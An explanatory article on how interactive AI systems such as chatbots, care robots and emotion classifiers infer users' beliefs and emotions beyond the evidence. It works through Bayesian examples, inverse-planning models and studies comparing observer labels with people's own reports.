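# Over-attribution of mental states by interactive AI systems: how they infer beliefs and emotions that users never expressed

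## What it means for an AI system to attribute a mental state to its user

Over-attribution happens when an AI system assigns its user a belief, feeling, desire or intention that the evidence does not support, or assigns one with more confidence than the evidence allows. The system may be a chatbot, a companion app, a tutoring program, a care-home robot or a tool an employer uses to monitor staff. Each starts from things a person says or does, such as typed words, a tone of voice, a long pause or a run of wrong answers. Many then infer what the person believes, wants, intends or feels, which is called a *mental-state inference*. People make such inferences about one another, mostly without noticing and not always correctly, so making them is not in itself a reason to object to an AI system.

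Chatbots often attribute mental states to their users, which is a separate matter from people attributing minds to machines. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play both user and assistant in more than 20,000 conversations, and labelled each message according to who credits whom with a mind. About 75% of the assistants' messages attributed some mental state to the user. The codebook's example is "It sounds like you have a great plan already". The share was about 17 percentage points higher when the user wanted personal guidance than in ordinary use. These figures may not hold for real conversations, because the users were simulated and the opening messages came from a benchmark that tests whether assistants foster dependence. The labels also score only the wording, so a sentence counts whether or not the user has the state or anything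 in the conversation points to it. Even "I'm sorry you're sad", said to someone who has just written "I'm sad", would count. The study therefore shows how often over-attribution could occur, but not how often it does.

### Mental states and the systems that infer them

Mental states include beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge, moods and emotions. Other people cannot observe them directly and have to infer them from outward signs. Sources disagree about whether fatigue is a mental state. The European Union's AI Act treats happiness, shame and amusement as emotions, but *Recital 18*, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. *Mental AI* (2026), a preprint about systems that act on what they infer about people's minds, classifies fatigue as a mental state. A camera system that infers fatigue from a driver's eyelids is therefore detecting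 a physical state under the Act's classification but a mental state under the preprint's.

The preprint is more helpful on the difference between observation and inference. A music service attributes a mental state to a listener if it concludes from late-night listening that the person is lonely and changes what it plays, but not if it only stores the genres the listener has ticked. An output can be a mental-state inference whatever its label. For example, a score labelled "engagement" is one if the people who use it take it to represent motivation. An inference also counts if the user never sees it.

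*Theory of mind* is the capacity to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain and predict behaviour. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) defines it as making sense of observable behaviour by reasoning about things that cannot be observed. The paper also distinguishes behaviour from the mechanism behind it. Someone who opens a door for a colleague may have worked out what the colleague wants, or may open doors out of habit, and an onlooker cannot tell which.

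Researchers still dispute whether language models have a mechanism for inferring mental states or only behave as if they do. Models often match people on stories that ask what a character believes, but small changes to the stories have made them fail, as *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The paper's own experiments had models from 2025 play games in which predicting an opponent improves the player's results. In one, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while an algorithm playing the employer chooses whether to inspect, adapting to what the player seems to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but caught up when a prompt told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. This is decent evidence that some models can track another agent's expectations.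 It applies only partly to conversation, because each round of the game ends with a payoff that exposes a bad prediction, whereas a chatbot that misreads a user may get no correction. The mechanism makes little difference to the person misread, so a system counts as attributing a mental state when its words, records or actions ascribe one.

A *user model* is whatever a system stores or computes about a user and uses to adapt its behaviour. It may contain no mental states, only a preferred language and a list of past purchases. *Emotion recognition* is the inference of emotion from faces, voices, bodily signals or text. The EU AI Act defines the term more narrowly. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, the Act's definition covers systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The content of a typed message is not biometric data,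 so a chatbot that infers loneliness from it is attributing a mental state but is not an emotion recognition system under the Act.

Systems differ more in what they do with their inferences than in how they reach them. In the examples that *Mental AI* gives, a tutoring system infers frustration and changes the difficulty of the next task, a companion chatbot infers loneliness and shifts to more intimate language, and a workplace system estimates stress or motivation and alters someone's monitoring or assignments. A care robot may change its distance and manner of speech. To test whether the mental inference affects the response, the preprint proposes holding the observed input fixed, changing or removing the mental interpretation, and checking whether the response changes. If the tutoring system would have offered an easier problem after three wrong answers without labeling the student "frustrated",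 the label didn't affect the response.

### The loop from observation to action

In *Mind Modeling*, Gena (2026) describes how a system could infer a user's mental states openly, as hypotheses that it revises. She criticises ordinary user profiling for going straight from patterns of behaviour to a preference or trait. She argues that the same hesitation can come from uncertainty, anxiety or avoidance, so a system has to keep considering several explanations to respond sensibly.

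Her framework is a loop. At time *t* the system receives raw observations *o*ₜ, such as words, gaze and facial expression. A perception step turns them into structured evidence: *E*ₜ = Percept(*o*ₜ). An update step revises the system's hypotheses about the user: *m*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*m*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *s*ₜ), where *m*ₜ is the current set of hypotheses, with their uncertainty, and *s*ₜ is the system's own internal state. A policy π selects an action based on the hypotheses, the internal state and the constraints of the context *c*ₜ: *a*ₜ = π(*m*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *c*ₜ). The user's response to that action supplies the next observation.

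Gena illustrates it with an assistive robot and an elderly user during a daily medication routine. At a check-in the user does not mention the medication and hesitates slightly. The robot records two pieces of evidence, an omission and a hesitation, and does not jump to a general verdict such as "poor at taking medicine". It holds three rival hypotheses, each with a confidence value:

- the user believes they have already taken the medication;
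- the user is uncertain or has forgotten;
- the user is avoiding the topic.

The robot then says it might be mistaken and asks whether the user has taken the medication today. It treats the answer as new evidence and updates its confidence values.

The example is sensible, but it shows how errors can arise before anyone looks at a confidence value. The microphone picked up a pause, and calling it "hesitation" is already an interpretation. The list of hypotheses also limits what the robot can conclude. It omits the possibility that the user did not hear the question or has a sore hip, and updating cannot add a missing explanation. Gena leaves the update rule *U* open, since different systems could implement it differently. The loop itself therefore does not guarantee that a confidence of, say, 0.8 is justified.

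She lists over-interpretation and "unwarranted confidence in inferred mental states" among the risks of the approach, and warns that systems may attribute beliefs or emotions that users never expressed, or influence users by acting on uncertain hypotheses. She recommends that systems make their uncertainty explicit, update cautiously, disclose what they infer and why, and let users contest it. The paper doesn't test the approach or these remedies empirically; an implementation was under way when she wrote it. She proposes measuring success by predictive accuracy and also by coherence over time, plausible revision and helpful explanations. A robot could do well on the last three and still be wrong about the person, because a mistaken interpretation can still be coherent.

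### Three separate faults

Suppose the robot skips the question and sends the user's daughter a message: "Your mother is avoiding the subject of her medication." Several things may be wrong with that message, and they need different fixes.

An AI system may attribute a mental state that the user's words and behavior don't support. If a user leaves something out and hesitates slightly, they could have forgotten it just as easily as be avoiding it, so a robot that infers avoidance has no evidence for choosing that explanation. Systems often make unsupported attributions indirectly, by reassuring the user. A chatbot that answers a practical question with "you're not broken" implies that the user feared being broken.

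An attribution may also have some support but be stated too confidently. If the user changed the subject twice last week when the robot brought up the pills, avoidance is a reasonable guess, but "is avoiding" presents it as a fact and rules out other explanations.

The third fault is acting on an uncertain inference as if it were certain, even when the system's confidence in its user model is appropriately modest. The robot might rate avoidance as only slightly more likely than forgetting and still send the message to the daughter, which makes sense under only one of the three hypotheses. Acting under uncertainty is unavoidable, and Gena's robot also does so when it asks its question, but the question makes sense under all three. Better estimates would not correct this fault, because it lies in how the system acts on them. The fault also allows a poor inference to have consequences. As *Mental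 AI* points out, a false or uncertain inference can play the same part in a decision as a correct one.

An attribution of a mental state is false if the person is not in that state, and unsupported if nothing the person said or did justifies it. If a robot tells a user, without evidence, that they are avoiding the topic of their pills, and they are, the attribution is true but unsupported. An attribution can also be well supported but false. For example, the user might say "I forgot" out of embarrassment, when the pills actually make them ill and they would rather not discuss it, and the robot might believe them. Praising the robot in the first case and blaming it in the second would reward guessing, since a system that guesses freely will sometimes be right. A reader with a transcript can often judge whether the user's words support an attribution, but judging whether it is true takes some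 access to the user's state of mind.

### The user's own account as the standard

The usual way to learn what someone feels or believes is to ask them. A *self-report* is the person's own statement of what they feel or believe, while an *observer label* is a state that someone else, human or machine, assigns to them. The preference for self-report has a long history in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), perhaps the most widely accepted view is that knowledge of one's own mind is more secure than other empirical knowledge, though not certain. Most philosophers also accept that people gain this knowledge by a method nobody else can use. Another tradition holds that people's authority about their own minds comes from the rules of conversation. On this view, someone who answers "I believe that it's raining" with "no, you don't" has, in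 ordinary circumstances, misunderstood how talk about minds works.

Self-report is the most common way to measure emotions, according to *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, because it permits more direct conclusions about felt experience than physiology or facial behaviour does. *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* makes a stronger case for self-report based on the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that people build emotions by categorising varied bodily sensations. If that theory is right, the same emotion can occur with different facial expressions and heart rates, and the same expression can occur with different emotions, so a smile does not refute a report of sadness. The same article adds that if self-reports deserve primacy, their biases matter all the more.

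Self-reports are biased. People can report a feeling only if they are aware of it and willing to disclose it, and they may say what they think the questioner wants to hear or what sounds respectable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection compares the person reporting to someone taking a turn with a kaleidoscope. Others do best to ask that person what colours they see, but the person may be dazzled, or colourblind without knowing it.

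The best-known evidence of error in self-reports concerns causes. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who attributed their preference among identical products to quality, when position on the table had apparently driven the choice. Later experiments by Petter Johansson and collaborators asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed only 28% of the switches. Some justified the choice they had not made, including one who claimed to love blondes after choosing a dark-haired woman. Wilson has since conceded that the 1977 argument does not apply to responses caused by the conscious self, and the encyclopedia's article on self-knowledge adds that the studies do not address access to current states. A user's word is therefore better evidence of what they feel than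 of why they feel it, so a chatbot's theory about the cause of someone's distress is hard to check by asking.

An attribution can also produce the self-report that is supposed to check it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Kate, who trusts her therapist's insight and believes him when he tells her, mistakenly, that she distrusts her mother. If asked, Kate will now report that distrust herself. *Mental AI* raises the same difficulty for machines. A system infers that a user is anxious, frames its questions and suggestions accordingly, and later finds that the user's reports agree. The system may have been right from the start, or it may have made the user anxious or taught the user to call something else anxiety. Agreement alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the preprint proposes experiments that delay disclosure of the system's interpretation, or show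 it to a random selection of users and compare their later reports with everyone else's. These are proposals, not findings, but the reasoning applies to any system that tells people what they feel and then asks them about it.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman has argued that, at least for sensations, a better instrument could not fully replace self-report. A brain scan can identify pain only because researchers first matched scans to what people in pain told them, so any errors in those reports carry over to the scan's results. Researchers can test reports against one another and against behaviour, but they have no agreed rule for how much weight to give each when they conflict.

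## How an uncertain inference becomes an overconfident one

The medication robot that Gena describes has to reweigh its explanations of a pause whenever a new cue arrives. The standard way to do so is Bayes' rule, which for a mental state takes the form

P(state | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | state) × P(state)

P(state) is the *prior*, the probability the system gives the state before it considers the present cue. P(evidence | state) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person in that state would produce the cue. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, the system multiplies prior by likelihood for every state on its list, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The results add up to 1 even if the true state is not on the list.

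### The hesitant user in numbers

Gena attaches no probabilities to her medication example, so the figures here are only illustrative. Before the check-in, the robot assigns a 40% probability that the user believes they have already taken the pills, 35% that they have forgotten, and 25% that they are avoiding the topic. It assumes that a user in the first state would hesitate 20% of the time, one who has forgotten 40%, and one avoiding the topic 60%.

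| State | Prior | Likelihood of hesitation | After one hesitation | Same cue counted three times | Same cue counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already taken | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Forgotten | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Avoiding the topic | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

For avoidance, 0.25 × 0.6 is 0.15. The three products add up to 0.37, and 0.15 divided by 0.37 is about 0.41. One hesitation has moved avoidance from the least likely explanation to the most likely, just ahead of forgetting, but the user still probably isn't avoiding the subject. If the robot now tells the daughter that her mother is avoiding it, the robot states as fact something it calculated to be only about 41% likely. The inference is sound, but the robot becomes overconfident when it reports the most likely explanation without its probability.

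The inference itself can also go wrong, most simply through a bad prior. Suppose the developers tuned the robot on patients whom doctors had referred for skipping their medication, so it starts with a probability of 0.50 on avoidance, with the other two states reduced in proportion. The same single hesitation now raises the probability of avoidance to 0.67. If avoidance is rare among the people the robot visits, with a *base rate* of 5%, the right answer is about 0.10. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. A base rate can also be right for a population but wrong for a particular person, such as one who has talked cheerfully about her pills every day for a year.

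A bad model of how mental states produce behaviour also makes the inference overconfident, because it supplies the wrong likelihoods. Only the ratios between likelihoods affect the result, so 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give the same result as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose this user pauses before every answer because she is hard of hearing or is speaking her second language. She would then hesitate equally often in all three states, so the ratios would all be 1 and the probability of avoidance should stay at its prior of 0.25. The robot raises it to 0.41 only because it assumes that she hesitates the way other people do.

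Evidence counted twice is harder to spot because it looks like thoroughness. A system may multiply the likelihoods of several cues only if the cues are independent given the user's mental state. One silence can easily be counted more than once. The speech module records a pause, the dialogue module records that the user did not mention the pills, and the camera records that she looked away. If the robot treats these as three independent hesitations, its estimated probability of avoidance rises to 0.68, and with five it reaches 0.84. Each extra count multiplies the odds of avoidance over forgetting by 1.5, although nothing new has happened. Hesitations on different days are better evidence, though still not independent if poor hearing causes them all. The robot can legitimately use Monday's result as Tuesday's prior, but it would be a mistake to record "avoids the topic" as a fact on Monday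 and treat that record as a new observation on Tuesday.

The last fault is a missing hypothesis. The user may simply have been distracted, perhaps by the television. If distraction is given a prior of 0.30, the other three priors are scaled by 0.7 to make room, and a distracted person hesitates 60% of the time, then the probability of avoidance after one hesitation falls to about 0.24, and distraction becomes the most probable explanation at 0.41. The cue and its likelihood under avoidance are unchanged, so much of the earlier support for avoidance came from the lack of a competing explanation. The omission also makes double counting worse. Without distraction as a hypothesis, counting the cue repeatedly pushes the probability of avoidance towards certainty. With it, counting the cue three times raises that probability only to 0.31, and no number of repetitions could raise it above 0.37,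 because a hesitation is equally likely under both states.

### Inverse planning

The inference needs likelihoods, such as how often avoidant people hesitate, but nobody has a table of them. One way to get them is to assume that people act sensibly to reach their goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may just have posted a letter. An observer can choose between such explanations by working out what a sensible person with each goal would do and checking which plan fits her movements. Planning goes from goals to actions, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to go from her actions back to her goal.

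Real people don't always take the best route, so the model lets them choose it only with some probability:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

In the *noisily rational* choice model, also called the Boltzmann model, the value of an action is how well it serves the person's goal, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the person acts at random. If one of two actions is better by one unit of value, the person takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. β also determines how much an observer infers from a single action. Suppose two goals are equally probable at first, and each favours a different action by one unit. After seeing one action, the observer's confidence in the matching goal is 73% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5. An observer who assumes people choose more reliably than they do will therefore be too confident about what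 they want.

Baker and colleagues tested the approach against human judgment. Sixteen participants watched dots move through simple mazes towards three lettered goals and, at pauses, rated how likely each goal was. The ratings depended on routes the dot had passed up. If it went round a wall that had a gap in it, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal just beyond the gap. A version of the model that let the goal change along the way correlated with the ratings at 0.97, against 0.82 for a version with a single fixed goal. In a second experiment, 16 participants judged the dot's goal at an earlier point in its path, and the correlations were 0.95 and 0.57. In a third, 23 participants saw several of a dot's paths and predicted where it would go next. A version that allowed for stops on the way did best, at 0.96, while the changing-goal version reached 0.54 and the fixed-goal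 version had no predictive value.

No single list of hypotheses performed best throughout, which is a problem for a designer who has to pick one in advance. A longer list isn't automatically safer either. Baker and colleagues point out that someone can always explain a path better by assuming more stops along the way, so a system that adds them freely will assign a purpose to every stray step. Their model gives complicated goals a lower prior, so it infers a stop only when the detour is large or recurs from different starting points. A chatbot that attributes a curt message to hidden resentment rarely has that kind of repeated evidence.

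The high correlations are good evidence of how people interpret simple movements, but they don't show that those interpretations are correct. The dots had no actual goals to check them against, and a model that matches human judgments will also reproduce their mistakes. Participants were also told that they were watching intelligent aliens, and in the first two experiments every candidate goal was marked on the screen, whereas an observer of a conversation has no such list.

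Extending the method from goals to beliefs and feelings requires more assumptions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out a method for jointly inferring what an agent wants and believes, then simplifies it by assuming that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly. That assumption is reasonable for a puzzle, but it rules out false beliefs, so the model could not represent a user who wrongly thinks she has taken her pills. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* notes that subtle social emotions require richer representations than goals usually do. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) proposes predicting what someone would do from beliefs and goals alone, comparing that with what they did, and inferring the emotion from the difference. That seems risky because the difference includes everything the model left out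 or got wrong, and the method would treat all of it as emotion.

A weakness of the choice model itself is that it treats every departure from the best action as random. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses it as a common default that can account for unsystematic mistakes, and acknowledges that it leaves out other forms of imperfect rationality. According to *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), it covers only low-level mistakes in carrying out an action. That paper also models people who pursue a mistaken version of their goal and people who plan only a few steps ahead. This matters for over-attribution because real failings are often systematic. If a man puts his pill box in the wrong drawer every evening, a model that allows only for random error may infer that he doesn't want to find it.

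### Lowering β when nothing fits

In the first maze experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people's ratings best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β at 2.0. The fixed-goal model couldn't represent a change of mind, so it had to treat detours as noise. A low β can therefore mean either that the person is erratic or that the observer's model lacks the real explanation. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a method by using β to measure how far the robot should trust its model of a person, rather than how rational that person is.

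Their robot is a small drone that has to fly past someone walking across a room. It assumes that the person is heading straight for a known spot. Instead of fixing β, it spreads its belief over about ten possible values, and after each step it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new belief in β ∝ P(observed step | β) × old belief in β

Steps straight towards the goal are more probable under a high β, so the drone shifts its belief towards high β and predicts a narrow path. Steps that veer away from the goal are more probable under a low β, so the drone widens its prediction and stays farther away. Between updates, its belief drifts back towards an even split between the values of β, so older steps count for less.

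The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, comparing the adaptive method with drones that kept β fixed at 0.05 or at 10. When people walked straight to the known goal, all three did about equally well. In another setting, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone had no information about. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the two fixed versions, which both came closer to the walker. When walkers headed for a spot missing from the drone's list, the distances were similar, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues research on the same problem.

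*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea from where people are walking to what they want, which is closer to a mental-state inference. A person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup, and the robot tries to learn the person's preferences from the movement. Its model includes three things the person might care about: efficient motion, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. Each hypothesis θ is a set of weights on these three, and β measures how closely the movement fits θ. The robot updates a joint belief over both. If some θ makes the movement look sensible, the robot assigns most of its probability to that θ and a high β. If none does, it spreads the probability over all the hypotheses at low values of β. At β = 0 every hypothesis predicts the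 movement equally well, so the robot learns nothing from it and keeps its prior.

Twelve people demonstrated movements to a robot arm. When they were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of them gave demonstrations from which the robot inferred the right preference with high confidence. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, the robot had low confidence in every preference, as intended. In a further study, 12 participants corrected the arm by pushing it. When they corrected something outside the list of features the robot could represent, the adaptive version ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted than a version that learned from every push. When the correction was on the list, the two did equally well. Participants reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes with the adaptive version, but they did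 not feel that it understood them significantly better. That is roughly what one would expect from a method that stops a robot learning a false preference but cannot identify the true one.

A robot with low confidence can ignore the input, give it less weight, or stop and ask. Deciding when asking is worth the interruption is a separate problem.

The method failed when participants began from a different position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred from those paths, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. β stayed high because the real motive was missing from the robot's list of hypotheses and a wrong one fitted the paths. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental problem that grows with the range of hypotheses, since in a rich enough set something will nearly always fit. Only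 more, and more varied, data can expose the error. Their method also cannot tell whether a low β comes from a missing hypothesis or from a wrong model of how people choose.

The medication example has the same problem. Under the robot's three original hypotheses, a hesitation has an overall probability of 0.37, or 0.44 with distraction added. A pause is unsurprising either way, so it doesn't show the robot that an explanation is missing, and nothing lowers β. The method works when behaviour is improbable under every hypothesis, as when someone veers off for no apparent reason. Pauses, short replies and changes of subject are ambiguous because so many states make them probable. Falling back on the prior also helps only if the prior is sound, since a robot that starts with a probability of 0.50 for avoidance will stay at 0.50.

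### Language models and the missing list

A chatbot built on a language model is further from this scheme. It produces text by computing probabilities for the next word, not for the user's mental states. "It sounds like you're avoiding this" may be a very likely sentence in a supportive conversation even when the user is unlikely to be avoiding anything. The user sees one interpretation in fluent prose. There is usually no explicit list of weighted hypotheses behind it unless a developer adds one, so nobody can look up how much weight the alternatives received or check whether the model counted a cue twice.

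Models do the same with ordinary requests. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) observes that they often answer an ambiguous request under a single interpretation without mentioning others. Models that reason at length before answering can spend thousands of words on a wrong interpretation and reinforce it. The paper instead has the model write out several interpretations, each with its own answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) goes further and rebuilds something like the Bayesian list. The model is prompted to list what the user might mean, and the system keeps a degree of belief in each reading, refining the likely ones and pruning the rest as the dialogue goes on. Each interpretation must imply a different factual answer, a check that guesses about feelings lack. The list also still omits any reading the model never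 proposes.

A single inference becomes more dangerous once a system stores it. Kim, Islam and Goel, in *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), describe an agent at Georgia Tech that introduces online students to one another. In their example, a student writes that he works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul. The agent records Seoul as his current location and recommends contacts on that basis until he objects. This error concerns a location, but an inferred mental state such as "anxious about exams" could enter a user model the same way and shape recommendations just as easily.

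Models can offer alternative explanations when asked. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It*, gave eight language models 604 short accounts of encounters in which another person's behaviour towards the narrator could be read as friendly or hostile. When asked to list as many plausible explanations as they could, the models used highly certain wording only about 5% of the time, ranging from under 1% to 9% across models. This is encouraging, but the request almost required a tentative answer, and certainty rose when a scripted user kept asking about the same event. The models were also explaining a third party's behaviour, not the user's own state of mind.

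In the same experiment, context acted like a shifted prior. When the narrator first mentioned symptoms of depression, the share of negative explanations rose from 30% to 39%, even though the account of the event was identical and a narrator's low mood is poor evidence of what a colleague meant by not replying.

Tentative phrasing is useful only if it tracks how weak the evidence is. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, report that models' confidence predicts their success poorly. They compared a model's internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed in whether they were ambiguous, and extracted a pattern associated with ambiguity. Strengthening the pattern changed the model's judgments of ambiguity, though only weakly. Fine-tuning that confined changes mostly to this pattern greatly improved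 *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy, without making answers less accurate. The models evidently had some information about ambiguity that their confidence did not fully reflect. It is an open question whether this result carries over to inferences about mental states, which can be uncertain even when the wording is clear. "I'm fine" does not have two readings, as "I saw her duck" does, but it is weak evidence of how the speaker feels.

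Models are also too confident on broader tests. In *CogBattery* (2026), which compares language models with people on cognitive tasks, models answered 66% of the calibration questions correctly with an average confidence of 86%, while people answered 72% correctly with an average confidence of 79%. In 47 of 54 models, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than in people. Models varied, however, and only 21 were both less accurate and more confident than people. The calibration questions were not specifically about minds. On separate stories about characters with false beliefs, models averaged 77% and people 98%, though at least 16 models answered every main question correctly.

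*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a game with hidden information. It recorded what a language model said it believed about the hidden state separately from the move it then made. The model was right in 1 of the 62 captures it made with high stated confidence, and four other configurations showed a weaker form of the pattern. The hidden state may have been nearly impossible to work out, in which case the model should have stated low confidence. Because the model could still win while wrong about the hidden state, a test that scored only wins would have missed the fault. Similarly, a chatbot's reply can comfort a user whose feelings it has misread, and a satisfaction rating would not reveal the error.

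## Why emotion recognition from text, faces and voices misreads people

An emotion classifier takes a sentence, a photograph or a few seconds of speech and scores it for each emotion on an explicit list, perhaps 0.7 for joy and 0.1 for fear. A chatbot's reply usually contains no such list. To build a classifier, developers collect examples, have people label each one with an emotion, and train a model until it usually scores that emotion highest. They then run the model on unlabelled examples.

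Developers usually train emotion classifiers on labels from observers, not from the people who wrote the text or spoke the words. The classifier therefore learns to predict which emotion an observer would name, and testing it against more observer labels measures only how well it does this. What the person felt affects the result only as far as observers can perceive it.

### What an observer label records

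Observers often disagree about which emotion a person is expressing, and the usual practice of keeping only their most common answer hides this. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) examined 6,902 Italian recordings in which speakers acted one of six emotions or spoke neutrally. Five listeners judged each recording. Individual listeners named the acted emotion 66% of the time, while the most common of the five answers matched it 79% of the time. Fear was the hardest to recognise. The most common answer was correct for only 67% of the fear recordings, and listeners often confused fear with sadness.

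If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the usual training label is "joy". Giordano and colleagues trained classifiers on such labels. These classifiers matched the listeners' most common choice 92% of the time when all five listeners had agreed, but only 44% of the time when that choice had just two votes. The team also trained classifiers on the full split of votes, 0.6 for joy and 0.4 for surprise in this example. These predicted the most common choice about as well, and their probabilities were much closer to how the listeners had voted.

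The classifier is better calibrated, but to listeners' judgments. Because the speakers were acting, the recordings cannot show how well either kind of classifier would work on people speaking sincerely.

### Authors and readers of the same post

The most direct way to test emotion recognition from text is to ask the people who wrote it. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted 729 of their own posts. The users marked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts from the same screenshots: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

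Li and colleagues measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose an author marks joy in 10 of 100 posts and a reader also marks it in 10, but only 4 posts are marked by both. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither marked, or 88 in total. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33. Kappa between authors and outsiders ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Agreement was better on anger, love and sadness, and worst on realization, relief and approval.

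Two other measures, precision and recall, separate the kinds of error. *Precision* is the share of a labeller's "joy" labels that the author also chose, and *recall* is the share of the author's "joy" labels that the labeller also chose. F1 combines the two. For the figures below, Li and colleagues calculated each measure separately for every emotion and then averaged the results (macro-averaging), so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

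| Labeller | Categories | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 28 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Demographically matched people | 28 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Other people | 28 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 7 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Demographically matched people | 7 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Other people | 7 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

A precision of 0.38 means that when the models assigned an emotion to a post, the author had not chosen it 62% of the time, on average across emotions. Matched human readers had the same precision but assigned fewer emotions. If every emotion behaved like the average, for every 100 emotions that authors chose, the models would find 50 and add about 82 that the authors had not chosen. Matched readers would find 29 and add about 47. The models therefore have a higher F1 but also add more emotions that authors had not chosen,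 which a ranking by F1 alone would not show.

Some of these errors are small, such as "excitement" where the author chose "joy". To allow for this, Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven broad groups. The models' precision rose only to 0.57, so many of their labels still fell in the wrong group.

The models also almost never labeled a post neutral. Authors marked 6.3% of their posts as neutral, or about 46 posts. Human readers did so for about 4%, and the models' majority vote for 0.1%, or about one post. The list of options does not explain the gap, because the models could answer "neutral" or "unrecognizable". When the researchers read the posts with the worst agreement, they found many that authors had marked neutral despite emotional wording. They also found the opposite problem, as when one author marked love, excitement and optimism for a post that introduced a pet dove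 in two short sentences with a smiley.

Models can agree with each other and still be wrong, because models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake. All five models gave the same answer on 84% of decisions on average, compared with 70% for the human readers. A developer who checks one model against another may mistake a shared error for accuracy.

One limit of the study is that writers labeled what their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt while writing. The researchers thought that 9.2% of these labels had no reasonable basis in the post, but kept them because nobody else can check what a writer felt. The models also date from around 2024, and current ones may well do better, but no model can recover information that the post does not contain. Giving the models the writer's age, gender and race improved their labels only marginally.

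### Voices

A voice might seem to reveal more than text, since people control their tone less carefully than their words. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested this by training models on observer labels for podcast speech, then comparing the models' output with speakers' own reports. Instead of named emotions, the study used two dimensions, *valence* (negative to positive) and *activation* (calm to excited). It measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Unlike ordinary correlation, this coefficient also falls when one set of ratings is consistently higher than the other.

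In one test, people gave monologues and rated their feelings immediately afterwards. A model working from the audio scored a respectable 0.48 on activation against observers' labels, but 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. Scores for valence were higher, with models working from transcripts reaching a little over 0.6 against observers' labels and about 0.3 against speakers' ratings.

Human observers did no better than this. Their activation labels, which rate how excited a speaker sounds, also showed no agreement with the speakers' own ratings, so collecting more observer labels would not obviously help, at least for activation. Their valence labels, averaged over each monologue, reached 0.35, the same as the best model after further training on speakers' self-reports from a second collection of recordings.

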